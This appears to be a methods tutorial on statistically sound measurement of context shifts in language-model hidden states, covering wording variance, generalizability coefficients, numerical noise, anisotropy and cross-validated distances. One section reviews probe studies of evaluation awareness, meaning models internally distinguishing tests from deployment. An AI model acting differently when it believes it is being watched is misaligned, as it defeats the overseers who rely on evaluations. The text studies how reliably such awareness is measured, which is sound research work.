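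$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z) = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_{wq}^2}{WQ}.$$

A wording's departure from the average affects all $Q$ shifts measured with that wording, so only averaging over more wordings can reduce it. For example, consider two designs that each use 400 prompts per context. If the variances were 4 for wordings, 1 for questions and 2 for their interaction, the variance of the average shift would be $4 + 0.0025 + 0.005 = 4.0075$ with one wording and 400 questions, but $0.4 + 0.025 + 0.005 = 0.43$ with 10 wordings and 40 questions.

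The researcher with one wording wouldn't notice the problem. The variance of the shifts across the 400 questions is 3, so the standard error appears to be $\sqrt{3/400}$, or about 0.09. The true standard error is 2.0, about 23 times larger. If the average shift over all wordings were zero and the departures from it followed a normal distribution, the researcher would still find a significant shift at the 5% level about 93% of the time.

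Other ways of spending 400 prompts per context do better still:

| Design | Wordings | Different questions | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 1 | 400 | 4.0075 | 2.00 |
| Crossed | 10 | 40 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Nested, 40 questions per wording | 10 | 400 | 0.4075 | 0.64 |
| Crossed | 40 | 10 | 0.205 | 0.45 |
| A new wording for every question | 400 | 400 | 0.0175 | 0.13 |

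For a fixed number of prompts, the best crossed design has $W/Q = \sigma_w^2/\sigma_q^2$, which here means four times as many wordings as questions. The last row matches a case described by Westfall and colleagues, in which every participant sees different stimuli and the ordinary analysis is correct. But it assumes 400 independent wordings, and few people could write that many without repeating themselves. Near-copies differ from the average in mostly the same way, so they count as fewer wordings. Crossing is also useful for other analyses, because comparing the geometry of the questions requires the same questions in every condition, and estimating a noise ceiling requires wordings as replications.

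Pairing every expert sentence with every beginner sentence has no benefit here. Ten sentences of each kind make 100 pairs, but the mean shift over all 100 equals the expert mean minus the beginner mean, and 10 pairs that use each sentence once give the same result.

### Noël's 36 framings

Two studies of evaluation awareness disagree about whether it grows with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), reported steady growth across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no steady trend among six Qwen 2.5 models and found that AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as size increased among three Gemma 2 models. Both studies used a difference in mean activations as a direction and measured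 how well it separated 400 test items.

Noël asked how much such a score depends on the prompts used to build the direction. He paired each of six evaluation framings with each of six deployment framings, which gave 36 directions per model, all built from the same task text. He scored each direction by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer. For each pair of framings, he then correlated the score with the logarithm of model size across four Qwen2.5 models.

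The three cases he displays all use the same evaluation framing, in which human supervisors watch the session. Only the deployment framing differs.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
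| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. A single model can strongly affect a correlation over four models, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest one. Noël acknowledges that the mixture of signs proves little by itself. If every slope were random noise, there would still be an 83% chance that all six evaluation framings produced both signs. The repeatability of the slopes is better evidence. When he split the test items into halves and fitted the slopes separately, the two sets agreed with a reliability of 0.874, after a correction for halving the number of items. The trends are therefore due to the framings rather than the choice of test items, at least for these four models. Both signs also appeared in two further families, although positive correlations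 were more common there (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2).

The directions also depend on the framing. Their cosine similarity was nearly 1 within a framing but 0.37 between framings, an angle of about 68 degrees. Reading only the last token instead of averaging over tokens made little difference, with a cosine of 0.35 between framings. About 27% of the variance in direction was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. A direction from one pair of framings therefore includes a shared component but is mostly specific to those framings.

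### The generalizability coefficient

Noël divided up the variance in the scores using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The theory distinguishes the object of measurement, here the model, from the facets, which are the conditions a researcher could have chosen differently, such as framings and test items. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance.

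The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance relevant to ranking the models that comes from the models themselves. With $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of test items, it is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}, \qquad \sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}.$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the error variance in comparing them. The terms $\sigma_{mw}^2$ and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ are the variances of the interactions between model and framing and between model and items, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the residual variance. A framing that raised every model's score equally would not change the ranking, so the error variance leaves out its effect. A second coefficient, $\Phi$, is for claims about the level of a score and includes such effects in its denominator, as *Language-model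 ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) explains.

For one framing and one block of items, $E\rho^2$ was 0.018. An unlimited number of items would raise it only to 0.021, because with $k = 1$ the term $\sigma_{mw}^2$ in the formula does not shrink as $n$ grows. The limit of 0.021 implies that this term is about 47 times the variance between models. An unlimited number of framings would raise $E\rho^2$ to 0.541, and the interaction with the items would then be the main limit on it.

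By convention, researchers often aim for a coefficient of 0.80, but adding framings alone can't achieve this with the variances measured in Qwen2.5. Noël estimates that about 9 framings would be enough if models differed as much as the published scores suggest, and 10 with the variances from OLMo-2. An analysis that treats the two sides of each pair separately requires 56 evaluation framings. The coefficient also depends on how the analysis handles the crossing. Treating the 36 pairs as independent draws, although they come from only 12 texts, raised the coefficient of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

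Four models are also too few to estimate the variance components precisely. The model's share of the variance was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, so the 0.8% figure isn't a reliable estimate for other models. In all three families, though, the interaction between model and framing accounted for more of the variance than the model alone.

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) found a similar pattern in model outputs. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or loss of memory, using five prompt formats. Among the five models that gave enough usable answers for this analysis, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the format. The coefficient was 0.348, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

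The expert and beginner study has only one model and ranks nothing, so the standard error of the mean shift is the right figure for choosing how many wordings and questions to sample. If the researcher later asks which of several models distinguishes experts from beginners most strongly, the coefficient becomes relevant, and the interaction between model and wording has to be estimated using data from those models.

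### Unstated choices and the diversity objection

The analyst's choices were the largest single source of variance in Noël's scores. One such choice was how the prompt file marked the end of a line, and Windows line endings once reversed the sign of one of his main results. The coefficient was 0.526 with the implementation fixed, but only 0.041 when the result had to hold across implementations. Chaudhary and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried three chat templates, the markup that separates the turns of a conversation, on one 20-billion-parameter model. The default template gave a substantially higher peak score than the others.

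Every prompt passes through the same code, so adding wordings or questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from analysis choices. A researcher can instead make those choices before looking at the results, publish them, and rerun the analysis under the main alternatives.

Noël answers the charge of artificial diversity by noting that the correlations from both published studies fall inside his range. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 contains nearly every possible correlation. The two studies also appear to have built their directions from the same 203 question pairs, so they may not be independent examples of how researchers write prompts.

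For the same reason, his data probably don't explain why the two studies disagree, although he attributes the disagreement to wording. The data do show that wording can reverse a trend. The studies used different models, which may be enough to explain the conflict. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen from their main analysis and tested a later generation of Gemma.

Noël also rechecked each study's main claim. Choosing the best of many layers inflates a score, but correcting for this lowered the correlation that Chaudhary and colleagues reported only from +0.600 to +0.561. Manek claimed that the signal peaks in earlier layers in larger models, but resampling the items moved the peak across 26% of the layers in the median case, which is too unstable to show a trend. Models' explicit judgements offer weak separate evidence of growth. Nayan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters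 raised the AUROC by only about 0.07.

Despite the objection, wordings of this kind can still change the conclusion. The size of the wording variance depends on the population of wordings, which a researcher has to describe before sampling from it. Ten sentences that one language model generated from a single request are likely to resemble each other and make the variance look small. Sentences from several authors, some stating the user's level and others implying it, would support a broader claim.

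### Choosing sample sizes from a pilot

A small crossed pilot can estimate the three variances. The researcher takes $u$ from other data, records $z_{wq}$ for, say, 6 wordings and 20 questions, and computes three mean squares. $MS_w$ is the variance of the wording means times the number of questions, $MS_q$ is the variance of the question means times the number of wordings, and $MS_{wq}$ is the variance left after removing both sets of means, with $(W-1)(Q-1)$ degrees of freedom. Then

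$$\hat\sigma_{wq}^2 = MS_{wq}, \qquad \hat\sigma_w^2 = \frac{MS_w - MS_{wq}}{Q}, \qquad \hat\sigma_q^2 = \frac{MS_q - MS_{wq}}{W}.$$

Mean squares of 82, 8 and 2 would give the variances of 4, 1 and 2 used above. A variance estimate can be negative, in which case researchers usually set it to zero. Hung points out that a negative estimate means only that the design couldn't separate the factor from noise. With human participants, the interaction can't be separated from measurement error when each combination occurs once. This problem doesn't arise with hidden states, because a fixed prompt produces the same ones every time, apart from rounding.

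The pilot has to measure shifts rather than the states themselves, because the two can vary by very different amounts. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial on experiments that sample both participants and items, gives an example in which differences between participants' overall scores make up 29% of the random variance, while differences in how strongly the treatment affects each participant make up less than 0.1%.

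Six wordings give a very rough estimate of $\sigma_w^2$. If the departures are normal, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 4 runs from about 1.5 to 25. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a generalizability coefficient from five models and obtained 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. Planning with a pessimistic value is therefore safer. The upper 80% confidence limit, for example, is nearly 9 here.

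The researcher also has to decide the smallest shift that would matter, perhaps based on how far irrelevant text of equal length moves the state along $u$. Suppose this shift is 2. A standard error of about a third of that (a variance of 0.44) gives roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the shift at the 5% level with 10 wordings, and a somewhat better chance with more. If $\sigma_w^2$ is 4, 10 wordings and 40 questions are enough. If it is 9, the study needs either 22 wordings with 40 questions (880 prompts per context) or 24 wordings with 20 questions (only 480).

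If the researcher can write only 10 wordings, the standard error with 40 questions is about 0.96 under the pessimistic value. The study could then easily miss a shift smaller than about 3, and adding questions would barely help. For the final analysis, the researcher can average each wording's shifts over the questions and test the 10 averages. This slightly understates the error because all the averages share the same questions, but it keeps the wording as the unit of replication. Publishing all 10 averages lets readers see whether one unusual wording produced the result.

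## Choosing where to read the state and how to scale it

After choosing the wordings and questions, the researcher in the expert and beginner study still has to decide which hidden states to compare and how to scale them. A 60-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 1,920 hidden states, and in some models a few coordinates are thousands of times larger than the rest. A poor choice of token, layer or scale can create a shift or hide one.

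### Which token to read

Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, two prompts have the same states up to the point where their texts diverge, apart from rounding error. A larger difference before that point means there is a bug in the code. For the same reason, the context has to come before the token whose state the researcher reads. If the question came before the sentence saying whether the user is an expert or a beginner, the question's states would be the same in both cases.

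Reading the same later token under both contexts removes differences in token identity, but not in position or length, and the context's words still affect that token's state. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) splits final hidden states exactly into contributions from each input token, and its method works for virtually all current transformers. If the context contains the word "new", the last token's state therefore includes a term for that word.

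*On the Geometric Structure of Token–Token Interactions in Deep Language Models* tries to isolate the effect of context further by keeping the target token and sentence frame fixed, varying the surrounding words, and subtracting from each layer's update the part that the token's own state can predict. The remainder captured differences between contexts more cleanly than the raw update did. Directions built without the subtraction steered the model's outputs less precisely and sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. A raw difference at a fixed token is still a reasonable starting point, but it reflects more than the token's interaction with its context.

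Averaging over the question's tokens also compares identical text, and it suits claims about the whole question, but it dilutes an effect that appears only at the end. If the last of 20 tokens shifts by 4 and the others don't shift, the average shift is 0.2.

Averaging over the whole prompt is riskier because the context's own tokens enter the average. With a 7-token context and a 21-token question, a quarter of the averaged tokens differ by design, so the average would separate experts from beginners even in a model that ignored the context while processing the question.

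Length can also affect this average through the start token. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found abnormally large values at start tokens and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, mostly from the shallow to the middle layers. A shared start token has the same state in every prompt, but its contribution to the average shrinks as the number of tokens grows. If one of its coordinates is 8,000, that token alone makes averages over 50 and 52 tokens differ by about 6 in that coordinate. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured a maximum value of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

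### Measuring the numerical floor

A shift has to exceed the change that comes from rerunning the same prompt under different computing conditions. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the order of addition changes the result. In BF16, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 is about 1.0078 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. If it adds the 1 earlier, the sum is exactly 1, because rounding removes each small number.

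Batch size changes this order because a graphics processor may split long sums among its cores when a small batch would leave some of them idle. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of a matrix on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for that row. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that the number of processors sharing a model can have a similar effect.

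Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the resulting changes in hidden states at four depths in three models. The table gives the median distance between the last prompt token's states when only the batch size (4, 8 or 16) differed, as a percentage of the state's length.

| Model | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.17% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.13% | 1.0% |
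| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00005% | invalid values | 0.49% |

BF16 was about eight times noisier than FP16, which matches its three fewer bits of precision. The noise did not drift systematically with batch size, and deeper layers were only about 1.6 times noisier than an early one. In Gemma, changing the batch size in BF16 moved the state slightly more than switching from FP32 to BF16 did. Gemma's activations exceeded the largest number FP16 can hold, so every FP16 state at the three deeper layers was invalid. A study should check for overflow before computing distances.

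For classifiers that read the prompt, noise changed only 0.076% of individual verdicts between runs. Generated text is less stable. With BF16, changing the batch size caused the two runs to diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases. A researcher who wants states from a generated answer should therefore generate it once and feed the same text back to the model under each condition.

To measure the floor in the expert and beginner study, the researcher can run about 50 of the prompts at several batch sizes, using the study's own precision and hardware, and compute the distances at every candidate layer. A few reruns in FP32 would show how much 16-bit arithmetic contributes to the floor. If FP32 needs too much memory, the researcher can use LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. The expert and beginner versions of each question should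 also run in the same batch, so that batch size can't differ systematically between contexts.

### How far surface edits move a state

Edits that change the tokens but not the meaning usually have larger effects than rounding. Code is well suited to measuring these effects because spaces around operators and the capitalisation style of names generally don't change what a program does. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) applies 24 such rewriting rules, one at a time. One rule adds a space after a full stop, which turns the tokens ".factor" and "ial" into "." and " factorial". Across nine models, changes in naming style flipped whether the output was correct in 9.26% of affected cases on average, and changes in spacing did so in 8.29%.

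Li and colleagues compared the states of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct before and after each edit at the last token of the altered sequence. The cosine similarity was almost 0 at the input layer, rose and usually levelled off in the middle layers, then fell at the last layer. It started low because they read the state at the edited text, and "ial" and " factorial" have different embeddings. A later token that the edit didn't touch would start with the same embedding in both versions, so these curves probably overstate the drift to expect in a study of context.

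Two spacing rules gave low similarity even in the middle layers, one that adds a space inside empty parentheses and one that adds a space between a closing parenthesis and a full stop. Li and colleagues suggest that the model represents the versions with and without the added space as different in meaning, and they say these rules match the ones that disrupt outputs most. But only the first is among the three specific spacing rules they name as most disruptive. The second left this model's accuracy unchanged at 70.41%, although gains and losses could have cancelled out.

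Li and colleagues also subtracted the states before each edit from those after it. On a two-dimensional map of these differences at a middle layer, the rewrite rules were clearly distinguishable. This suggests that even an edit that preserves meaning can move the state in its own repeatable way. Li and colleagues instead take it as evidence that middle layers represent meaning well, but the rewrites don't change the meaning.

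An earlier study, *Semantics or spelling?* (Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel, 2024), found similar fragility in ordinary words. It replaced one letter in each of 68,000 words and compared the representations of the original and edited words in models such as GPT-2 and BERT. One swap could remove up to 60% of what the paper calls a word's semantic identity, and 100 words of surrounding text did little to help. Words made of fewer tokens were more sensitive. For example, GPT-2 encodes "contenders" as one token but "contelders" as four.

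A misspelling can make a word harder to identify, so it isn't purely a surface edit. Both studies also read the state at the edited text, so neither measures how much of the effect reaches the end of a prompt. The researcher can measure this by removing a full stop from the system prompt, doubling a space or capitalising "user", and reading the state at the last token in each candidate layer.

### Large coordinates and misleading similarities

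A high cosine similarity between two states may not show that they are closely related, because unrelated texts can have similar states too. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this tendency, called anisotropy, as the average cosine between randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words typically are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a separate baseline from the similarity scores for each layer.

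One large shared coordinate is enough to cause the problem. The vectors (0, 3, 4) and (0, 4, −3) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If the first coordinate is 50 in both, the cosine becomes

$$\frac{50^2 + 3\cdot 4 - 4\cdot 3}{50^2+3^2+4^2} = \frac{2500}{2525} \approx 0.99,$$

although the other two coordinates are as unrelated as before. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses the general version of this result to explain why certain tokens look alike across unrelated images.

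The distance between the two vectors is about 7.1 in both cases, because subtracting one vector from the other cancels any value they share. But if the first coordinate is 50 in one vector and 40 in the other, that coordinate alone accounts for two-thirds of the squared distance. A large constant therefore distorts cosines, while a large variance distorts distances and can also distort cosines.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found both problems in older models. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed over 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In BERT's layer 11, removing one coordinate changed which tokens looked similar, and the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones.

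Newer models vary widely in how many directions hold most of their variance, and the average cosine between random states can miss this difference. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied 21 models and found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers they focused on. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both reached 0.99, but capturing 98% of the variance took 3,477 directions in OPT and only two in Qwen3.

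The choice of token also matters. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that the last tokens of different prompts had average cosine similarities of only about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models, but 0.8 in Pythia. A study therefore needs a baseline from its own model, layer and token position.

Because of anisotropy, the numerical floor is best compared with the size of the context shift rather than the length of the state. If two unrelated states of equal length have a cosine of 0.99, the distance between them is 14% of that length. Rounding noise of 1% of the length is then about 7% of the distance between unrelated prompts, and a larger share of a small context shift. If the cosine were 0.2, the same noise would be less than 1% of the distance between unrelated prompts.

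The spread of cosines needs measuring too. In 4,096 dimensions, cosines between random vectors with uniformly distributed directions have a standard deviation of about 0.016. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.033 when comparing what neighbouring layers of a Llama model added to the states of different tokens. A cosine of −0.1 is about three standard deviations from the mean using the measured value, but more than six using the theoretical one.

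### What rescaling can hide

The usual corrections for large coordinates can also remove the effect of the context.

| Method | What it does | What it corrects | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | subtracts an average state | a large constant shared by all states | the whole average shift, if each context has its own average |
| Standardisation | also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation | single coordinates with a very large variance | effects in those coordinates |
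| Removing dominant directions | deletes the directions with the most variance | a few directions that dominate every distance | any effect along them |
| Whitening | gives all directions equal variance and removes correlations | dominant and correlated directions | effects in high-variance directions, or real effects under amplified noise |

Subtracting the same average from every state changes the cosines between states but not the shifts, because the average cancels in $h_E - h_B$. Subtracting a separate average for each context makes the mean shift exactly zero.

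Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardisation worked best, improving the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring did little for the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates had exceptionally high variance. Removing the top seven directions did little for the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing the values with their ranks helped in every layer, but often less than the other methods. These results are a reason to try standardisation first, but a method that works for word meanings may not be the best for detecting a context.

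Standardised distances also depend on the choice of coordinates. A rotation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged would alter them, but it would not affect distances computed after full whitening.

Removing dominant directions is harder to justify. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traced extreme last-layer coordinates in many newer models to a tendency to predict frequent words. If a model chooses more common words for beginners, part of the real shift could lie in those coordinates. In GPT-2 and XLNet, however, Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed the models' predictions.

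Keeping only the dominant directions can be just as harmful. At certain layers of Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues could not identify a text's language better than chance from the directions that held 98% of the variance, but they could identify it with 96% to 99% accuracy from the remaining directions.

Whitening needs far more data than the other methods. The study's 800 prompts can show variance in at most 799 of the 4,096 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,297 with an estimated variance of zero. Whitening can't divide by zero, so the researcher has to assume something about those directions, and the result may depend on that assumption. The covariance can cover either all variation between prompts or only the noise, as in the crossnobis distance.

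The averages and standard deviations used to standardise each coordinate should come from neutral prompts that contain neither context. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each context, and its averages in the two contexts are 6 apart. Its standard deviation across both contexts together is about 3.2, so standardising with the study's own data would shrink the gap from 6 to 1.9. The numerical floor, the surface edits and the paraphrase baseline all need the same scaling as the context shift, because rescaling changes them too.

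### Fixing the choices before the test

The researcher should choose one token position, one layer and one scaling without using the test wordings or questions, and write these choices down before looking at the test data. For the expert and beginner study, the last token is a sensible position and standardisation based on neutral prompts is a sensible scaling. The researcher should also report the unscaled result beside the scaled one.

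The layer is the hardest to choose in advance. One approach is to use a different context with an obvious effect, such as an instruction to answer in French or in German, and pick the layer where it causes the largest shift relative to paraphrase shifts. But the best layer for detecting language may not be the best for detecting the user's expertise.

Researchers can instead set aside some of the real data for choosing the layer. In the earlier example, holding back 3 of the 10 wordings and 10 of the 40 questions, and testing only the remaining wordings on the remaining questions, would raise the standard error from 0.66 to 0.78. If that increase is too large, they can name several layers in advance and correct the test for searching over them. They can still report results from any other layer, position or scaling as exploratory.

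## Measuring distance with cross-validation

After choosing the token, layer and scaling, the researcher in the expert and beginner study can average the hidden states over the 10 wordings of each context and compute the distance between the two averages. This distance will be large even if the context has no effect, because the peculiarities of 10 wordings never cancel completely. A cross-validated distance corrects for this by combining estimates of the shift made from different wordings. Neuroscientists developed the method for brain recordings, and it works on language models only if the researcher divides the wordings properly.

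### Why an ordinary squared distance is too large

For one question, let $\bar h_E$ be the average state over $n_E$ expert wordings and $\bar h_B$ the average over $n_B$ beginner wordings. Each average is the context's true mean plus what is left of the wordings' departures, so $\bar h_E = \mu_E + \bar e_E$ and $\bar h_B = \mu_B + \bar e_B$. If $\delta = \mu_E - \mu_B$ is the true difference, then

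$$\lVert \bar h_E - \bar h_B\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2\,\delta^{\top}(\bar e_E - \bar e_B) + \lVert \bar e_E - \bar e_B\rVert^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero over repeated draws of wordings, because the departures are as likely to point one way as the other. The last term is a square, so it can only add. For independent wordings,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar h_E - \bar h_B\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \frac{V_E}{n_E} + \frac{V_B}{n_B},$$

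where $V$ is again the variance due to wording, summed over dimensions.

Suppose wording causes a variance of 1 in each of the 4,096 dimensions. An average over 10 wordings then has a variance of 0.1 per dimension, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 0.2. Even if the true distance is zero, the expected squared distance is 4,096 × 0.2 = 819.2. If the dimensions vary independently and normally, its standard deviation is only about 18. A researcher who repeated the study with new wordings would therefore get roughly 819 again and might mistake the agreement for a successful replication.

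The bias also distorts comparisons between distances, because it depends on the number of wordings and how much they vary. If the study also had a neutral context with only one wording, and there were no true differences between the contexts, the expected distance between expert and neutral would be 4,505.6, over five times the expected distance between expert and beginner. A layer that is more sensitive to wording will also show larger distances between contexts.

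Correlated noise can make ordinary distances misleading. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) simulated pure noise for four conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions, and tested which of two hypotheses better matched the distances among them. Ordinary distances favoured one hypothesis in about 77% of simulations, while cross-validated distances favoured each in 50%.

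The bias also affects measures used on language models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines a signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the mean difference between two classes, divided by the sum of their variances. With 10 independent examples per class and no true difference, this ratio averages about 0.1.

The sampling variance can be large. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that, in the datasets where steering worked worst, the differences for single pairs of prompts were on average more than four times as long as their mean. The mean of ten unrelated vectors of equal length is about a third as long as each vector, so with only 10 wordings, a mean difference a quarter as long as the individual differences would be no evidence of a common shift.

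### Multiplying independent differences

The bias arises because the squared distance multiplies the wordings' departures by themselves. To avoid this, the researcher can put five wordings of each context in one group and five in another. Each group, or fold, gives its own estimate of the difference, $d_1 = \delta + \varepsilon_1$ and $d_2 = \delta + \varepsilon_2$. Multiplying them gives

$$d_1^{\top}d_2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \delta^{\top}\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_1^{\top}\delta + \varepsilon_1^{\top}\varepsilon_2.$$

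If the errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent and average to zero, the last three terms also average to zero, and the expected value is exactly $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The errors don't have to be normally distributed.

Two cases in two dimensions show the difference from an ordinary distance:

| Difference in fold 1 | Difference in fold 2 | Cross-validated distance | Squared length of the averaged difference |
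|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | (2, 0) gives 4 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −0.5) | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | (0, −0.75) gives 0.5625 |

The averaged difference always gives the larger value, by a quarter of the squared distance between the two fold differences, so the correction grows as the folds disagree more.

With $M$ folds, the researcher averages the products of all pairs of different folds:

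$$\tilde d = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m\neq n} d_m^{\top}d_n.$$

Walther's *Estimating representational dissimilarity measures* shows three ways to combine four scanner runs: multiplying one half by the other, multiplying each run by the average of the rest, and multiplying every pair. With equally weighted runs and all possible splits, all three give the same number. A single split into halves is noisier because it leaves out some of the pairs.

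The cross-validated distance can also be written as a comparison of ordinary distances. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that

$$d_1^{\top}d_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(\lVert \bar h_{E1}-\bar h_{B2}\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar h_{E2}-\bar h_{B1}\rVert^2\bigr) - \tfrac12\bigl(\lVert \bar h_{E1}-\bar h_{E2}\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar h_{B1}-\bar h_{B2}\rVert^2\bigr).$$

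This is the distance between contexts minus the distance between different wordings of the same context. $D_q$ used paraphrases in the same way.

Caplette and Lippé recommend a modified version that adds the distances between contexts within each fold. It was slightly more reliable on recordings of the brain's magnetic fields and more accurate in simulations. But it assumes that the errors in the expert and beginner averages from the same fold are unrelated. Matched sentences such as "The user is new to this subject" and "The user is an expert in this subject" violate this assumption because they share a frame. If that gave the two errors a correlation of 0.5, the modified version would average −409.6 in the running example with two folds and no true difference. The standard version would still average zero, so it is safer for matched sentences.

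Cross-validation works better for some measures than others. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that it applies to distances computed by multiplying a difference by itself. A cosine or correlation also divides by the length of each vector, which noise inflates. An earlier attempt to cross-validate the correlation distance could require the square root of a negative number. Caplette and Lippé's version avoids this, but they say that removing the bias completely would require a model of the noise.

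### Negative estimates and the cost in variance

The −0.5 in the table is a valid estimate, although a true squared distance can't be negative. It means the two fold differences point more than 90 degrees apart. If the contexts don't differ, about half of the estimates should be negative, according to *Estimating dissimilarities* in the documentation for rsatoolbox, a software package for these analyses.

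Setting negative values to zero would bring back some of the bias. In the running example with 10 folds, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 19. With no true difference, replacing every negative value with zero would raise the average from zero to about 7.6, and leaving negative values out would raise it to about 15. The researcher should keep negative values when averaging over questions and when plotting results, and should not take square roots of individual estimates.

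Cross-validation makes the estimate more variable because it leaves out the products of each fold with itself. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues show that with $M$ folds, the part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise grows by a factor of $M/(M-1)$. Two folds double it, five raise it by 25% and ten by 11%. In the running example, the standard deviation is 18 for the ordinary distance, 26 with two folds and 19 with ten. A true squared distance of 100 would stand out clearly with ten folds, whereas the ordinary distance would rise from about 819 to 919.

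The extra variance from cross-validation isn't always worth accepting. In simulations by Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, ordinary distances identified the correct hypothesis more often than cross-validated ones when noise was independent and equal across conditions, because a constant bias doesn't change which distances are larger. Ordinary distances are unlikely to have this advantage here, since the expert and beginner study tests whether a single distance exceeds zero.

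These standard deviations also assume that all 4,096 dimensions vary independently. If the same total variance were spread over only two directions, the standard deviation with ten folds would rise from 19 to about 860. Holmström and colleagues found that variance among texts in Qwen3-8B was nearly that concentrated. Concentrated variance also makes approximate significance tests less reliable. In *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016) derived a test based on the normal distribution. Even with 30 independent voxels (small cubes of tissue in a brain scan), large positive values were more common than a normal distribution would predict. A sign-flip test doesn't need the normal approximation.

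### Whitening and the crossnobis distance

Whitening reduces the influence of noisy directions. Suppose wording causes a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the differences measured in two folds are (8, 2) and (−6, 2). The second coordinate is the same in both folds, but the dot product is −48 + 4 = −44. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changes the differences to (0.8, 2) and (−0.6, 2), and their dot product is 3.52.

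Full whitening also corrects for correlated coordinates, so that two coordinates that vary together don't count as two separate pieces of evidence. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise, the crossnobis distance is

$$d_1^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}d_2.$$

Many authors also divide by the number of dimensions. $\Sigma$ should describe how states vary across different wordings of the same context, with the question held fixed. If it also included variation between contexts, whitening would shrink the effect under study.

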